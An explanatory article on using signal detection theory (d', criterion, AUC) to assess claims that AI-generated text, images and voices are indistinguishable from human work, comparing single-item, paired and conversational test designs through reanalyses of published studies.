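# Testing whether AI output is indistinguishable from human output: single-item, paired and unprompted designs

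## What "indistinguishable" claims, and how signal detection theory measures it

Studies of indistinguishability measure whether judges can tell AI output from human work. The material may be essays, portraits, recorded voices or live conversation, and the judges may be people or other AI systems. When the judges do badly, researchers often report that the AI output is "indistinguishable" from human work. But studies use different procedures, and the same judges can score quite differently on the same material depending on the procedure. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, lie detection and memory.

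Different tests can lead to different conclusions about whether people can detect AI writing, even when the texts and the judge's ability stay the same. Suppose a judge reads 200 short texts one at a time, 100 written by people and 100 by a language model, and says whether each is AI. The judge dislikes accusing anyone wrongly, and says "AI" to 50 of the AI texts and 16 of the human ones. A newspaper could report that readers miss half of all AI writing. If the judge instead sees the same texts in pairs, one human and one AI, and is asked which is which, the judge gets 76 of the 100 pairs right. The newspaper could then report that readers spot the AI three times out of four. If the texts appear in the judge's morning newsletter with no question attached, and the judge never remarks on them, the report would be that AI writing goes unnoticed. The 76 depends only on the judge's ability, while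 the 50 and the 16 also depend on how sure the judge wants to be before saying "AI".

### Four claims under one word

In its strongest sense, "indistinguishable" means that AI and human items come from the same distribution, so the output holds no information about its source and no judge, however skilled, could beat chance. A weaker claim is that the output holds some information about its source, but no person, model or statistical classifier can use it. A still weaker claim is that the judges in a particular experiment did not use it. The weakest is that people who had not been asked to look for AI output did not notice it.

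*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) makes the main distinction in this list, between the absence of information, which it calls a "failure of encoding", and the failure to extract it, a "failure of readout". The usual Turing test cannot separate the two, but the paper's experiment does. Judges saw pairs of answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-5. When people were asked to pick the human answer, their sensitivity was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no discrimination. It was 0.77 when they were asked to pick the AI answer. A simple statistical model, using a dozen features such as punctuation, typing errors and length, sorted the same material with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 as a judge had a sensitivity of about 2. These results support the claim that these people could hardly find the human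 answer, but not the claim that the answers carry no trace of who produced them.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap with language models as the judges. Classifiers that only count words separated human from AI texts almost perfectly in two German collections, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but many of the language models' answers were near or below chance.

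One successful judge is therefore enough to refute both of the stronger claims. A classifier's failure doesn't establish them, because it may only be a poor classifier. Success on one collection may also not carry over to another. When Laubrock applied a classifier trained on the newspaper segments to short chat messages, it ordered them the wrong way round. A collection can hold plenty of information about which of its items are AI without containing any general mark of AI authorship.

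Authors easily move from one of these claims to another. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort photographs and Midjourney images on a website, and suggests that accuracy would probably be even lower among people scrolling, who look at an image for a fraction of a second and suspect nothing. That may well be right, but it is a conjecture about what people notice unprompted, and the evidence comes from people who knew they were looking for AI-generated images.

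### The three protocols, and a confusing label

In a single-item test, also called a yes/no test, the judge sees one item and says "AI" or "human". *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses data of this kind from 1,667 adults, who each judged 20 portraits, one per screen. In a paired test, or two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the judge sees one AI item and one human item and must say which is which, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. In an unprompted design, people encounter AI output without being asked to look for it, and researchers count who notices.

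A study can combine paired and single-item protocols. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) showed 46 Polish master's students five pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair an AI had created. Gajewska then showed them three single pictures and asked whether they thought an AI had created each one.

Strictly, "forced choice" refers to a choice between items on the same trial, but many authors use it for any test with a fixed set of answers. Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, explicitly count single-item trials with two answer options as forced choice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners one voice at a time and call this a "binary forced choice task". Gray, Davis and colleagues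 (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, use "forced-choice" for their one-face test and "2AFC" for their two-face test. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, state that showing two buttons under one portrait does not make a task a 2AFC.

The label "forced choice" matters because a paired test protects against a bias that can affect single-item tests. A judge who is reluctant to say "AI" can answer "human" for every item in a single-item test, but must label one item in each pair as AI. A reader who assumes that "forced choice" means a paired test may credit a single-item study with this protection, and will also apply the wrong formula to its percentages, because the same ability produces different scores in the two designs. It is safer to identify the design by the number of items shown at once than by the number of response options.

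### Two curves and a cut-off

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard working account of the model behind the measures. Each item produces some amount of evidence in the judge, which here means how AI-like the item seems. Human texts vary, as do AI texts, and the judge's attention wanders, so each kind of item produces a spread of values. In the model, both spreads are bell curves. If the judge can tell the two kinds apart at all, the AI curve lies further to the right, towards "AI-like", but the curves usually overlap.

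The judge says "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, which is the part of the AI curve beyond the cut-off. The false-alarm rate is the share of human items that the judge calls AI, which is the part of the human curve beyond the cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

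We can work back from the two rates to the curves using the function z, which any spreadsheet can compute. z(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

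Put the mean of the AI curve at a, the mean of the human curve at h and the cut-off at k, all in standard deviations. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, z(hit rate) equals a − k and z(false-alarm rate) equals h − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off and leaves the distance between the curves. That distance is the sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

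Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives k − (a + h)/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. This is the criterion, c:

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))/2

A positive c means the judge leans towards "human", requiring more than the neutral amount of evidence before saying "AI". A negative c means the judge leans towards "AI".

For the imagined judge, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate 0.16. The z-values are 0 and −0.99, so d' is 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99, and c is −(0 − 0.99)/2, or about 0.50. Suppose an editor then complains that the judge lets too much AI text through, and the judge lowers the cut-off by one standard deviation. Hits rise to 84% and false alarms to 50%. d' is still 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, but c falls to about −0.50. A reporter who looked only at the AI texts would see detection rise from 50% to 84%, even though the judge is no better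 at telling AI text from human text.

With equal numbers of AI and human items, a judge who favors neither answer gets about 54% of single items right at a d' of 0.2, 69% at 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. Published figures fit these values well. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, the same participants averaged a d' of 0.85 and 65% correct on faces, and 0.20 and 54% on voices. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an average d' of 1.64 as slightly better than random guessing, although a judge who favors neither answer would be right about 79% of the time at that level.

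Pavão's paper errs in the other direction, with a title that claims more than its results support. Participants were right on 51.78% of the AI images and 55.76% of the real ones, so the false-alarm rate was 44.24% and d' was about 0.19. That sensitivity is small but not zero, and Pavão had picked the most realistic of several generated images each time.

The sign of c depends on two conventions that vary between papers. Some papers omit the minus sign from the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov note. Others treat "human" rather than "AI" as the signal, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged. In the voice study by Lavan and colleagues, for example, a hit is a human voice that the listener calls human.

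### Why a hit rate alone says nothing

A judge who says "human" to everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, whether they noticed no differences or noticed them all and chose not to report them. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, d' cannot be calculated from these rates. Most researchers by convention enter d' as 0 in such a case, but this placeholder is not evidence that the judge cannot tell AI output from human output.

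The opposite habit, calling most items AI, makes a judge look better if only its detection rate for AI items is counted. Kim and colleagues gave the portraits from their human study to 19 vision-language models, which are AI systems that read both images and text. One model, claude-opus-4.8, flagged 96.2% of the AI portraits, against 84.7% for people, but it was right on only 31.8% of the real photographs, against 85.7% for people. Combining both rates gives a d' of about 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for people, so people were better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

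Overall accuracy is a better guide than the hit rate, but it still mixes sensitivity with criterion. In the same study, claude-fable-5 identified every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, for a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. Adults in their twenties scored 88.5%. The model was much more sensitive, with a d' of 3.41 compared with 2.33 for the young adults, but its bias toward answering "AI" (a criterion of −0.97) lowered its accuracy to about the same level as theirs. The best criterion depends partly on how common AI items are.

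### The curve of hits against false alarms

A judge with a given sensitivity could put the cut-off anywhere. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the judge never says "AI" to the corner where the judge always does. If the judge cannot discriminate, the two rates are equal at every cut-off and the curve is the diagonal. The better the judge discriminates, the more the curve bows away from the diagonal towards a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. The imagined judge's cautious and lenient results are two points on one such curve.

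The area under the curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn AI item looks more AI-like to the judge than a randomly drawn human item, so it is also the share of pairs the judge should get right in a paired test. When both bell curves have the same width, AUC equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/√2. For the imagined judge, d'/√2 is 0.70 and AUC is 0.76, which gives the 76 correct pairs in the earlier example.

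AUC is especially useful when a judge gives nearly every text the same answer. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 plain-prompt conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so hits and false alarms provide almost no information. Laubrock therefore ranked the texts by the probability the model gave to "AI" relative to "human", much as one would use a person's confidence ratings, and computed AUC and d' from that ranking.

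### Below chance

Sometimes AI items look more human to the judge than the human items do, which makes d' negative and puts AUC below 0.5. Gray and colleagues asked two groups of people with ordinary face-recognition skills whether single faces were real. The groups called only 30% and 31% of the AI faces "not real", and their average d' values were −0.49 and −0.47. Super-recognizers, people with exceptional face-recognition skills, averaged 0.02.

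Stanislaw and Todorov mention two sources of negative values, sampling error and judges who mix up the response buttons. Both occur, but neither explains well results this large and consistent. A reluctance to say "AI" doesn't explain them either. As Laubrock points out, a response bias shifts the judgment of all items alike, so it cannot make the evidence for "AI" stronger in human texts than in AI texts. Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants were also below chance in the paired test, where such reluctance cannot affect the choice. The remaining explanation is that judges respond to a real difference but misinterpret which source it indicates. Earlier work that Gray and colleagues draw on proposes that AI faces look more average and more familiar than real ones, and that people take this as a sign that a face is real.

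The study by Zhao and colleagues shows such a reversal almost in isolation. GPT-4's answers to the stories tended to be longer than people's. When GPT-4 acted as judge, it tended to choose the longer answer both when it had to find the AI answer (d' = 0.79) and when it had to find the human one (d' = −1.11). The judge was using information in the texts both times.

A negative d' is therefore evidence of a difference, because someone who reversed the answers of Gray's participants would do better than chance. Reporting such a result as "people could not tell" confuses a judge who is systematically wrong with one who is guessing, and the output is not "indistinguishable" in either of the two stronger senses.

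Averages can also hide discrimination. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on Laubrock's chat messages, +0.07 on the newspaper segments and +0.68 on the textbook summaries. The mean, −0.02, would suggest that the model could not tell human and AI text apart at all, when it separated them quite consistently in two of the three collections, but in opposite directions.

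### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d' cancels out the cut-off only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. They may not be, since texts from one language model could easily vary less than texts from a hundred different people. Suppose the human curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge with the cut-off at 1 has 50% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d' of about 1. The same judge with the cut-off at 0 has 98% hits and 50% false alarms, which gives a d' of about 2. Moving the cut-off therefore doubles d', which is supposed to be free of bias, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same.

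Researchers can use confidence ratings to test whether the two curves are equally wide. They need more than one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, because a pair of equally wide curves will fit any two such numbers. If judges answer on a scale from "surely human" to "surely AI", the researcher can later place the cut-off between any two neighbouring steps, and each cut-off gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the z-values of the hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates should give roughly a straight line. Its slope, as Stanislaw and Todorov show, is the standard deviation of the human curve divided by that of the AI curve. A slope of 1 supports the assumption of equal widths. In the example above, the slope would be 2, and the researcher should report the area under the fitted curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate (about 0.81) in place of d'.

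Such ratings take little effort to collect. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts judged single images as real or AI and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Together the two responses form a ten-step scale, which gives nine points on the curve instead of the one point that the real-or-AI answers give alone.

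## Choosing between single items and pairs

The imagined judge who gets 76 of 100 pairs right would get at most 69 of 100 single texts right with the same ability, so percentages from the two formats can't be compared directly. Converting both to d' makes them comparable when certain assumptions hold, and experiments that used both formats show where those assumptions fail. Newer systems are better than the generators in those experiments, so the results are better evidence about test design than about how well people detect AI output today.

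### One sensitivity, two percentages

Suppose half the items in a single-item test are AI. The judge does best with the cut-off midway between the two curves, at a distance of d'/2 from each mean. Let Φ(x) stand for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It reverses the function z: since z(0.84) is about 1, Φ(1) is about 0.84. With the cut-off at the midpoint, the judge catches a share Φ(d'/2) of the AI items and correctly passes the same share of the human items, so overall accuracy is the same again:

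best single-item accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

A pair needs no cut-off. The judge picks whichever item seems more AI-like, and is right whenever the AI item produces more evidence than the human item. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d', but it varies more than either amount does alone, because both items contribute their own variation. Each has a variance of 1, the variances add up to 2, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2. The judge goes wrong only when the difference falls below zero, which is d'/√2 standard deviations below its average. So

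paired accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

Dividing d' by 1.41 instead of 2 is the whole advantage of the paired format under the standard model.

| d' | Single items, best cut-off | Single items, cautious judge (c = 1) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 68% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 92% |

The cautious judge in the third column has a cut-off one standard deviation above the midpoint. At a d' of 1, this judge catches 31% of the AI items and wrongly flags 7% of the human ones, for an accuracy of (31 + 93)/2 = 62%, but still gets 76% of pairs right.

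The formulas can also be reversed to calculate d' from p, the share of correct answers. For pairs, d' is √2 × z(p). For single items, it is 2 × z(p) when the judge favors neither answer. A score of 70% corresponds to a d' of 1.05 on single items but only 0.74 on pairs. Misreading the label "forced choice" can lead someone to apply the single-item formula to paired results, which overstates d' by 41%.

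Nichols and colleagues provide some evidence that d' is more consistent between formats than accuracy is. They tested the same 227 people in two formats, using digitally altered photographs of faces. On 27 trials, people saw an altered and a genuine photograph side by side. On the other 23, they saw a labelled example of each, one after the other, and then had to say whether a third photograph was altered or genuine, a format that psychologists call ABX. Accuracy was 75% on the pairs and 63% on the ABX trials. Mean d', calculated with a separate formula for each format, was 1.07 on the pairs and 1.02 on the ABX trials. Putting the average ABX hit and false-alarm rates into the ordinary single-item formula would have given about 0.6, making the same people seem much less able on the ABX trials. The agreement depends on the ABX formula, which assumes a particular way of comparing the third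 photograph with the two examples.

### Why paired accuracy equals the area under the curve

The conversion from d' assumes bell curves of equal width. By the area theorem, AUC equals the share of pairs an unbiased judge gets right, whatever the shape of the curves.

Paired accuracy equals the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate. In a random pair, the human item's evidence acts as a cut-off. The judge is right if the AI item's evidence exceeds it, and the chance of that is the hit rate at that cut-off. Paired accuracy is therefore the average hit rate across the cut-offs that human items supply. Those cut-offs fall evenly along the false-alarm axis, because a randomly chosen human item is as likely to rank in the top tenth of human items as in any other tenth. The average hit rate is therefore the average height of the curve, which equals the area under it because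 the axis runs from 0 to 1.

AUC is therefore better for comparing results across formats when the curves differ in width. Research on memory suggests that they often do. In these studies, people either say whether they have seen an item before or pick the familiar item from two. Jang, Wixted and Huber, in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (2009), fitted three models to both formats at once and found that one with unequal widths explained the data best. *Separating sensitivity from response bias* (2002) also concludes that the traditional model distorts estimates of accuracy across the two formats, but it recommends models with two separate memory processes, in which people's underlying accuracy was the same in both tests. For AI detection, a d' from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate gives a rough forecast of paired accuracy,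 and a researcher who has collected confidence ratings can make a better one.

The theorem applies only if the two items in each pair are independent random draws, the judge has no preference for either position, and seeing the items together does not change how AI-like each one seems. Real experiments can break each of these conditions.

### Position bias

In a paired test, a judge can't lean towards answering "human", but can lean towards the item on the left or the clip that played first. A judge with a d' of 1 who moderately favors the left might be right on 89% of the pairs with the AI item on the left and 58% of those with it on the right. Overall accuracy is then 73%, compared with 76% for an unbiased judge. A stronger preference lowers accuracy further, and a judge who always answers "left" scores 50% at any level of ability. Most researchers put the AI item on a random side, which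 prevents the bias from favoring either kind of item but doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

The remedy is to record the side and treat "left" as the answer to detect. The hit rate H is then the share of "left" answers when the AI item is on the left, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "left" answers when it is on the right. Nichols and colleagues calculate sensitivity this way:

d' = (z(H) − z(F))/√2

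For the judge who favors the left, H is 0.89 and F is 0.42, which again gives a d' of 1. In their own data, H averaged 76.0% and F 25.5%, so people were right about equally often on the two sides. These averages can hide individual preferences, because people who favor the left cancel out people who favor the right, so it is best to calculate d' separately for each judge.

Perception researchers have found such biases to be common. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in which people saw two stimuli in succession. They found little support for the belief that the procedure is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. In a new experiment, they compared it with two successive yes/no judgments with the same timing, and the √2 advantage did not appear as the model predicts.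 *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) describes order effects in published data as "strong and prevalent". These studies presented stimuli in sequence, so they bear more directly on recorded voices than on two portraits side by side, but they are still a good reason to check the √2 prediction against data.

### What pairs do not remove

A paired test does not correct mistaken ideas of what AI output looks like. A judge who believes that smooth skin indicates a real photograph will repeatedly choose the wrong portrait.

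Pairs also do not correct for differences between the two sets of material that have nothing to do with AI. Nichols and colleagues note that the format suits items that differ in a single attribute, which the judge knows in advance. If a study compares students' essays with AI essays whose spelling has been corrected, judges can pick out the AI essay by its lack of mistakes, and a direct comparison makes this easier. Gray and colleagues checked their face images for such differences. The real photographs had slightly more saturated colours than the AI faces (0.36 against 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1), while brightness and contrast did not differ significantly. Further analysis gave little sign that people were using the colour difference.

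Finally, a paired test provides no false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense. A result of 85% on pairs doesn't determine how many honest students a teacher with the same ability would accuse, because that also depends on where the teacher sets a cut-off, and a paired test doesn't require one.

### A direct test of the conversion

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, randomly assigned 529 listeners to hear recorded speech either as single clips or in pairs. Half the clips came from two public collections of a woman reading aloud, one in English and one in Mandarin. A text-to-speech model trained on the same recordings produced the other half. Listeners in the single-clip group heard 20 clips and decided whether each was real or fake. Those in the paired group heard 20 pairs, each with two versions of the same sentence, and decided which clip was fake. All listeners could replay the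 clips freely and received no feedback. Because assignment was random and both groups heard clips from the same set of 100, a difference between the groups can only reflect the format, apart from sampling error.

Listeners correctly judged 70.35% of the single clips and 85.59% of the pairs. Mai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the context that a reference recording supplies. But the standard model predicts some improvement even without that context, and calculating how much would help in assessing their explanation.

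In the single-clip group, listeners caught 1,841 of 2,522 fakes, a hit rate of 73.0%. They called 837 of 2,598 real clips fake, a false-alarm rate of 32.2%. The z-values are 0.61 and −0.46, so d' is about 1.07. The criterion is about −0.08, close to neutral, so an overall bias towards either answer barely lowered the group's accuracy. For pairs, the model predicts Φ(1.07/√2), or about 78% correct. Listeners of unchanged ability would therefore show roughly half of the 15-point gap between the formats. The other half, from 78% to 86%, needs another explanation. It is unlikely to be chance, because each group made more than 5,000 judgments.

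The paper also reports AUC values of 73.83% for listeners who had heard no examples of fake speech beforehand and 75.54% for those who had. Both values come from the single-clip group only, which Mai and colleagues chose because automated detectors also judge one clip at a time. By the area theorem, they predict about 75% accuracy on random pairs, which widens the gap to the paired group's 86%. They also count against one possible explanation for the gap, that the real and fake curves differ in width, because the area theorem doesn't depend on the widths. Two much higher values in the same paper, 95.51% and 94.04%, are based on many listeners' averaged ratings of each clip, so they predict a crowd's accuracy on pairs rather than one person's.

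A regression in the paper estimates that the paired format raises listeners' scores by about 30 points, twice the difference in accuracy. The scores weight each answer by the listener's confidence, so the 30 points are not a gain in correct answers.

The paper's title states that humans "cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes", and the abstract reports that listeners spotted fakes 73% of the time, which is the hit rate for single clips. The 86% result for paired clips appears only in the body of the paper. Both figures are accurate, but the abstract omits the second, along with the false alarms on real speech.

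### Matched pairs and mixed judges

The excess most likely arose because the pairs were not random. Some sentences sound odd whoever reads them, perhaps because they contain a rare name or an awkward pause. A listener who hears such a sentence on its own has to guess whether the oddity comes from the sentence or from a machine. In a same-sentence pair, both clips share the oddity, so the remaining differences come from the voice.

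The model can include this. If r is the correlation between the evidence from the two items in a pair, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) instead of 2, and

paired accuracy = Φ(d'/√(2(1 − r)))

This is the ordinary formula when r is 0. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 1 and a d' of 1.07 gives 86% correct. An r of 0.49 reproduces the result of Mai and colleagues, so the excess would disappear if about half of the variation in how fake a clip sounds were common to both clips in a pair. Nobody has measured that correlation for these recordings, but a value near 0.5 is at least plausible for two versions of the same sentence in the same woman's voice.

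Closer matching would raise the score further, and at a correlation of 0.9 the same listeners would get 99% of pairs right. A researcher can therefore produce almost any paired result above 78% by choosing how closely to match the items, even though the listeners' sensitivity to single clips stays at 1.07. A paired percentage means little without a description of how the researcher formed the pairs.

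A memory experiment supports the idea that matching helps, even though similar items might seem harder to tell apart. In *Event-related potentials during encoding coincide with subsequent forced-choice mnemonic discrimination*, 43 people saw pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen earlier. They were more accurate when the other picture was a lookalike of the one they had seen than when it was a lookalike of some other picture. They also answered faster, taking 2.1 seconds on average instead of 2.4. The signal-detection explanation is the same as for the sentences. Some pictures feel familiar whether or not a person has seen them, and their lookalikes do too.

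Another part of the excess may come from pooling many listeners' answers in the single-clip figures. Suppose two listeners each have a d' of 1.5, but one is reluctant to say "fake" (a criterion of 0.75) and the other is quick to say it (−0.75). The first catches 50% of the fakes with 7% false alarms, and the second catches 93% with 50% false alarms. Pooling their answers gives a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, which corresponds to a d' of only 1.15. With pairs, neither listener needs a cut-off, so both would get 86% right and pooling wouldn't lower the score.

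The size of this effect depends on how widely criteria vary. In Gray and colleagues' study, where untrained participants judged single faces, the standard deviation of c was between 0.4 and 0.6. If it was about 0.5 among Mai and colleagues' listeners, a typical listener's d' was closer to 1.2 than to 1.07, and the forecast for pairs rises from 78% to 80%. That closes about a quarter of the gap and lowers the correlation needed to explain the rest to about 0.36. Calculating d' for each listener and then averaging would avoid most of the problem, provided each listener has judged enough clips to give stable rates.

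Another possible explanation is that hearing two versions together makes people notice features they would miss in either one alone, which is closer to what Mai and colleagues suggest. Lasting learning seems unlikely because accuracy stayed level over the 20 questions. A third group hearing a real and a fake clip of different sentences would help separate the explanations. That group should score about 80% if the advantage comes from matching the sentences, but nearly as well as the matched-sentence group if any genuine recording is a useful reference.

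### Faces shown singly or in pairs

Gray and colleagues also used both formats, but recruited a separate sample for each instead of assigning people at random. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, an image generator. Each pair consisted of an AI face and a photograph of a different person of apparently the same gender and ethnicity, a far looser match than the same sentence in the same voice. The participants were super-recognizers, ordinary volunteers from a laboratory database, and ordinary people recruited online. Each sample had between 54 and 76 people.

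The online controls identified 31% of the AI faces when they saw one face at a time, and got 42% of the pairs right. The paper describes accuracy on pairs as "somewhat higher" than in the first experiment, but the 31% is a hit rate, which counts only the AI faces. The controls' mean d' of −0.49 and criterion of 0.34 imply that they correctly judged about 54% of the real faces to be real. Averaging 31% and 54% gives an overall accuracy of roughly 42% on single faces, so nearly all of the apparent 11-point advantage for pairs comes from comparing a hit rate with an overall accuracy.

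The two formats also give fairly similar results when measured in d'. The table compares the results on pairs with those predicted from each group's single-face d'.

| Group | AI faces caught, single | d', single | Pairs right, forecast | Pairs right, actual | d', pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online controls | 31% | −0.49 | 36% | 42% | −0.32 |
| Database controls | 30% | −0.47 | 37% | 42% | −0.31 |
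| Super-recognizers | 41% | 0.02 | 51% | 54% | 0.18 |
| Online controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% | 48% | −0.09 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 70% | 64% | 0.58 |

The forecast for the untrained controls is lower than their accuracy on single faces because the √2 advantage also applies to systematic errors, so a judge who tends to mistake AI faces for real ones should do so more consistently in pairs. The controls scored below chance on pairs, but not as far below as forecast. All three untrained groups had a d' about 0.16 higher on pairs. For any one group, a gap of that size could easily arise between two samples of about 60 people. The agreement between the three suggests a small real effect, but the trained super-recognizers' d' changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. None of the groups showed the large advantage for pairs that Mai and colleagues found.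 This is what one would expect if that advantage came from close matching.

The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent benefit of an intervention, as the results from the trained groups show. In about five minutes of training, people saw AI faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or a badly drawn hairline, judged ten faces with feedback, and then saw the faults again. The share of AI faces that online controls correctly identified rose by 20 points, from 31% to 51%, but accuracy on pairs rose by only 6 points, from 42% to 48%.

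Most of the 20 points came from the controls' greater willingness to call faces fake, as their criterion fell from 0.34 to almost zero. Had it stayed at 0.34, the improvement in d' would, under the model, have raised their hit rate by only 7 or 8 points. After training, they called about half of the AI faces and about half of the real faces fake, so they were no longer systematically wrong but still could not tell the faces apart. The super-recognizers' improvement was more useful, because they caught 64% of the AI faces, up from 41%, while their implied false-alarm rate stayed at about 37%.

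Criterion shifts don't account for everything, because training also raised d' less on pairs than on single faces. The gain was 0.39 on pairs and 0.71 on single faces for super-recognizers, and 0.23 and 0.42 for controls. Training may have added less on pairs because the untrained groups had already gained a little from direct comparison. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, since every figure comes from a different sample.

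### When the two designs differ in more than format

Many comparisons between formats are weaker than these. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (a 2021 preprint, published in PNAS in 2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues ran one experiment in each format on a public website. Both used ten-second clips of actors, and in the deepfakes a neural network had altered the face. In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw deepfakes beside the original videos and picked the fake. In the second, 9,492 people saw one video at a time and used a slider that ran from completely confident it was not a deepfake to completely confident it was.

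People did better on the pairs. On half of the 56 pairs, more than 83% of participants were right, whereas in the single-video experiment paid participants were right on 66% of their attempts and unpaid visitors on 69%. But the experiments differed in more than format. The researchers chose the deepfakes for the pairs from those that had fooled their own detection model, and left out faces with obvious flicker. They drew the single videos at random from another part of the collection, where some had distracting shapes floating across the screen. Visitors in the paired experiment learned the right answer after each pair, while participants in the single-video experiment saw only a computer model's estimate, which was sometimes wrong.

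The conversion at least shows that the gap between the experiments isn't surprising. On single videos without added visual obstructions, visitors caught 68% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged 22% of the real videos, excluding answers at the exact middle of the slider. That gives a d' of 1.22, which predicts 81% accuracy on random pairs, close to the median accuracy of 83% across the actual pairs. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the experiments used such different videos.

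The change of format matters more in the paper's comparison between people and the leading detection model of the time. In the first experiment, 82% of visitors who saw at least ten pairs beat the model, but Groh and colleagues were comparing people's accuracy on pairs with the model's 65% accuracy on 4,000 single videos. With a neutral cut-off, 65% corresponds to a d' of 0.77, and a detector with that sensitivity should get about 71% of random pairs right. It could score higher still when each deepfake is shown beside the video it came from. In the second experiment, people and the model judged the same single videos. The model was right 80% of the time, and only 13% to 37% of people beat it, depending on the group. This comparison is fairer, although those 50 videos happened to be easier for the model than the full set.

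### Which format to use

Pairs are better for testing whether judges can perceive any difference between AI and human items. They suit comparisons between two generators, or between groups of judges that may differ in suspicion, because a difference in suspicion can't be mistaken for a difference in ability. They also suit experiments on training or warnings, which tend to shift judges' criterion for calling an item AI-generated. Pairs take somewhat longer per trial. In the study by Gray and colleagues, untrained online controls typically took 2.2 seconds to judge a pair of faces and 1.6 seconds to judge a single face.

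Single items are necessary for studying decisions, such as how many fake applications a recruiter would let through and how many genuine ones the recruiter would reject. They also allow a fair comparison with software that scores one item at a time. They are often the only option when an AI item has no natural human counterpart. Even when a counterpart exists, people outside an experiment rarely hear both a real and a fake version of the same message. A single-item study should report hits and false alarms separately and collect confidence ratings, so that others can calculate an AUC and compare it with paired results.

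Choosing between matched and random pairs needs as much thought as choosing the format. Matched pairs give judges the best chance of finding a difference, so a failure to find one is more informative. If people can't pick out the synthetic voice even when both clips contain the same sentence, they are unlikely to manage it with a single clip. Success on matched pairs supports only the conclusion that people can hear the difference when they have the human version for comparison. Random pairs are the right choice for estimating the AUC of single items. A researcher with enough participants can assign some to matched pairs, some to random pairs and some to single items, using the same material throughout.

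## Running a conversational test with one partner or two

A chat partner's replies, unlike a photograph, depend on what the judge asks, so the results of a conversational test reflect the judge's skill at asking questions as well as at reading the answers. The best-known conversational test, the Turing test, has a single-item form and a paired form. With one partner, the judge chats with either a person or a machine and says which it was. With two partners, the judge chats with one of each and picks the human. Researchers often call these the two-party and three-party versions because they count the judge as well.

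### Turing's game and the 70% figure

In 1950, Alan Turing described a game for three people. A judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore measured against the man's success rate rather than a fixed percentage. If judges caught the man 80% of the time, a machine that they also caught 80% of the time would be doing as well as he did.

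Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the partner correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion itself. A 70% threshold would be a lenient criterion for indistinguishability, since 70% correct with two partners corresponds to a d' of 0.74.

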